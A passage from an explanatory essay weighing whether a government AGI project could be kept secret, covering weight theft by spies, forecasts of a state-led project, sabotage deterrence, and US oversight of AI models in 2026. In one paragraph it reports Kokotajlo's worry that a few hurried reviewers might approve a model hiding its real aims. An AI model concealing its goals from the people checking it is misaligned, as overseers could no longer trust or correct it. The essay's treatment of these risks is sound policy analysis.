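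The threat of punishment also has to outweigh whatever other countries offer informants. Scher proposes that, under a treaty restricting AI research, governments pay people who report secret projects and grant asylum to them and their families. An American program that rewards people for reporting financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A rival state could make similar offers without a treaty, and would probably prefer that the informant stay in the job and keep reporting.

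### Theft without publicity

Grimes's formula counts only leaks that expose a secret, so it leaves out spies, who don't want the secret to come out and may pass information to a foreign government for years. Through such spies, Stalin learned about the bomb during the war, years before the American public did.

An AI project has more to lose from one theft than the Manhattan Project did. Fuchs could hand over a bomb's design, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and separation plants, and did not test a bomb until 1949. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a file, so a country that stole one would need enough chips to run it but could skip the years of work that went into making it. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is that China might steal the weights of a model able to do AI research on its own and immediately use it to build better ones. A stolen training method is also valuable,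 and a person can memorize one.

Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority, even if a company did everything it could to stop it. The expert thought that only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10 percent. The investor Marc Andreessen went further and assumed, without offering proof, that China was already downloading American labs' research every night. These judgments date from 2024, and the companies may have improved their security since, but the worry is still current. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the developers' work on encryption, which the companies are responsible for protecting.

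RAND's highest security level is meant to protect against an attacker with 1,000 or more specialists, who might recruit staff, tamper with hardware before delivery, and study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside. According to AI Frontiers, defending against such an attacker would take a level of security that AI research has never had. Keeping a model internal, with no connection to the internet, does prevent one kind of copying, in which outsiders train their own model on the answers of one that is online. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with o1.

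A rival might discover the same method without stealing it. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found weaknesses in encryption, according to their joint statement, which VandeHei quotes. Two governments with similar chips and models could likewise arrive at the same method within months, each believing that it alone had the secret.

If a theft succeeded, the rival would have good reason to hide it, since the project would otherwise change its methods and look for the spy. The project's own government might also find out and keep quiet, to avoid embarrassment or to feed the spy false information. Both governments would then know roughly how close the project was to AGI, while the legislature that paid for it and the people living next to it would not.

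## Would a government choose secrecy?

A government that could hide the progress of an AGI project might still choose not to. Secrecy slows research and keeps out people who might catch mistakes, and a rival that uncovers a hidden project may react worse than it would to an open one. So far, Americans who want or expect a state AGI project have said so in public, and the projects they describe are less secretive than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests.

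### How secret the proposals are

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A sum that large could hardly be hidden under a budget heading like "expediting production", as Manhattan Project money was, so the public would know that the project existed and roughly what it was for. Security would protect the methods and the finished model from foreign spies.

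The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in a public report to Congress in November 2024. China could therefore read about the aim before any project existed, whereas Groves's project started in secret.

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a national AI project that the government has started. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 under the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. It links the department's supercomputers and laboratories with universities and companies so that AI can propose hypotheses, design experiments and run equipment. According to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), official descriptions compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. In July 2026 the department chose the first 278 research projects from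 more than 5,000 applications, and universities lead 168 of the chosen projects.

Some of the Genesis Mission's work is secret. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that seven of the program's 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, and that the AI will search the results of classified weapons tests. But the Department of Energy published the list of challenges. Genesis is also not a state AGI project, because it aims to speed up science rather than build AI that can do nearly all intellectual work.

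American officials seem to like the Manhattan Project comparison because it suggests speed and victory. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post by the Energy Department: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". An administration trying to hide an AGI project would probably not advertise the comparison, although a publicized program could also be good cover for a secret one.

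### The odds of a government project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report, describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The organizers asked about the first AI system that lets a team do AI research ten times faster than it could without recent AI. They wanted to know how likely a government-led project is to build that system, assuming that it is first built in the United States and by 2035. They defined a government-led project much like a state AGI project, by government control of both the training and the finished model.

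The organizers showed the participants data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the AI developments. The participants made estimates, discussed them and could then revise them, without having to reach a consensus.

Their average estimate was 34 percent, with an average 90 percent interval of 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. The discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the forecast for a similar question was only 13 percent at the time. Informed people evidently thought a government project was plausible, but the 34 percent is a rough guess. It also predates the government's interventions of 2026. One reason for doubting that a project would happen was that AI might advance too fast for the government to organize one in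 time, and AI has advanced very fast since.

The participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, or about 16 percent overall (0.34 × 0.46). They did not estimate how secret a project would be, and military or intelligence control is only a loose guide to secrecy, because the Department of Energy is a civilian agency with secret weapons laboratories and the military runs many public programs. They thought the most likely form was a consortium of several AI developers (14 percent). A consortium would probably have more insiders than a single contractor (9 percent) or a government laboratory (4 percent), so it would be harder to keep secret.

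### Why leaders might want secrecy

The most obvious reason for secrecy is to stop rivals from copying the work. This requires hiding the methods and the model weights, but not the project's existence. AI methods have spread quickly around the world since 2017, and Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, think that even this limited secrecy would probably fail and hold back American research too.

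A government might also choose secrecy to avoid setting off a race. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used to think that openness about AGI would lead to an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety. He changed his mind, and explained in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever the leader announces. But his earlier view would be closer to the truth if China is not racing yet, because an announcement could still make it start.

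A third reason for secrecy is fear of an attack. A rival might try to destroy the project if it believed the project was about to give its owner lasting military dominance, and would be less likely to try if it thought success was years away.

Leaders may also want secrecy for domestic reasons. Kokotajlo expects them to fear a public backlash and a shutdown, and notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. He thinks the heads of an AI company would still tell the president, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

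### Would rivals sabotage it?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would find and disable any attempt by one state to dominate the others through superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has four premises:

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival, whether the rival controls it or loses control of it.
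2. Other states can find the project. Satellites would easily spot a huge compound in the American desert, and spies can read the developers' messages.
3. Other states can disable it. They could get insiders to tamper with the training data, hack the cooling system or, as a last resort, bomb the site.
4. The project cannot protect itself well enough. Building a data center underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it.

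If this is right, secrecy would not protect the project and could endanger other sites. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to accept inspections, so that a rival can tell a destabilizing project from a data center that serves customers.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI project. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop the project. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks harmless. But they concede that a state might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very rapidly.

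That concession helps the case for secrecy, because a government could lower the risk of attack by hiding such rapid progress. If the doubts are right and an attack is unlikely, a government has less to fear from being open. But secrecy also has a danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states can disagree about which is stronger and go to war with both expecting to win. Hiding progress would make that mistake more likely.

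### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from what supporters of a race already believe: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If so, a rival has good reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

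- The rival has not realized what superintelligence could do. But then the United States has no reason to race.
- The United States misleads the rival about how far it has got. They think this is unlikely to work, because the rival can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- The rival expects to win. But then the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

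Espionage creates a further dilemma. If the rival can steal the research, it can keep up. If it can't, it may attack.

They conclude that both states would do better to hold back, as long as each trusts the other to do the same. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above about 11 percent. That threshold is very low, but it depends on the invented payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above 50 percent. Secret projects are a problem in either case because they make each side less confident that the other is holding back.

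Katzke and Futerman make a strong case against hiding a huge project altogether, but a weaker one against the second way of avoiding war, which is to hide the project's progress. Power lines and construction reveal much less about a project's progress than about its existence. Katzke and Futerman also assume that outsiders could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which is doubtful when companies train their own models in the same kind of building. They concede in a footnote that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites.

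### A few dozen people checking the work

Kokotajlo worries more about the effects of secrecy inside the project. He guessed in 2025 that developers typically announced a new ability three to nine months after they first had it, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet for longer while their AI builds better AI. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the latest models could be trusted, and in their hurry they might well approve a model that was hiding its real aims. Even if the model was safe, a tiny group would have enough power to take over the government.

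Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. Compton's limit for an acceptable risk was three in a million, and the calculations put the actual risk below that. A few people decided for everyone on Earth whether to accept it. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, based less on calculation and more on speculation.

He proposes that developers publish how capable their internal models are, post their safety arguments for public comment, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. This would reveal some things to China, but he thinks China would learn most of them anyway, as Stalin learned about the bomb.

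Defenders of secrecy can reply that a classified project could still have strong internal checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, a separate team to estimate the risks, and a way for staff to dissent anonymously. These would help, particularly against a reckless director. But everyone involved would need access to the secret, so far fewer people would be looking for mistakes than Kokotajlo wants.

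### A misleading comparison?

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, though Gibbons finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear launch does its damage directly, whereas much of the harm from AI could come later, when other people misuse a released model. Keeping a project secret does not stop people from misusing models that are already public. A government could keep its most dangerous models unreleased, but that would leave even fewer people in charge of them.

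Chessen and Martell, a former American diplomat and a former Pentagon AI chief, prefer the Apollo program as a model. It cost about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project, but it was public and civilian. They argue that AGI will be useful in countless fields, that a country gains most by using it widely, and that people will only use AI they trust. A secret military project would destroy that trust. Their argument is persuasive if the benefits of AGI arrive gradually. If a lead of a few months could decide a war, a government would care much less about public trust, and it could run a secret project while companies kept selling AI to everyone else.

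*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that other states may fear a purely national project, and proposes an American-led project with several allied democracies instead. It accepts that this would be less secure.

### China's reasons

Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if China is not trying to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent need to race either. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) does describe a race, but the lessons it discusses are about talent and steady research funding, not secrecy.

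China probably has more reason than the United States to hide any progress toward AGI. It has less compute and depends partly on foreign chips, so a visible success could lead Washington to tighten its export controls. Its government also has less to fear from the press or the legislature, which makes a secret easier to keep at home. Secrecy has worked for China before, when American analysts misjudged how close it was to a nuclear bomb in 1964.

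But China also does well in an open contest. Chessen and Martell note that it adds about five times as much power generation each year as the United States, and they think it excels at the huge construction projects AI requires. Its most likely course is a mix of openness and secrecy, as with the chipmaking machine in Shenzhen.

### What the American government kept secret in 2026

By the end of 2026 the US government had a good deal of control over private AI models and was saying little about how it used that control. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.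 The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

This secrecy concerns oversight of companies that still decide when to train a model, and that own and run the result. The workshop report gives two hypothetical cases that would not count as a government-led project. In one, the president receives daily reports on a company's training run and could stop it, but the company keeps the model. In the other, a company must give the government a copy of a finished model, but the government has no say over its training. A combination of the two could count. Early access for testing and orders to withdraw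 a model do not amount to such a combination, because the government neither directs the training nor has a copy to use as it likes.

The government might be able to go further under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might also use the act to control who gets AI chips, which could in effect ban large training runs outside a government project. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, and companies that lost their chips would notice.

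The government has been open about its interest in advanced AI. In November the Justice Department launched a Super Intelligence Task Force. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) says it is supposed to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". But the public can't see what officials learn from testing unreleased models or why they hold some of them back. This already resembles part of Kokotajlo's prediction, since a few company leaders and officials know what the newest models can do before anyone else does.
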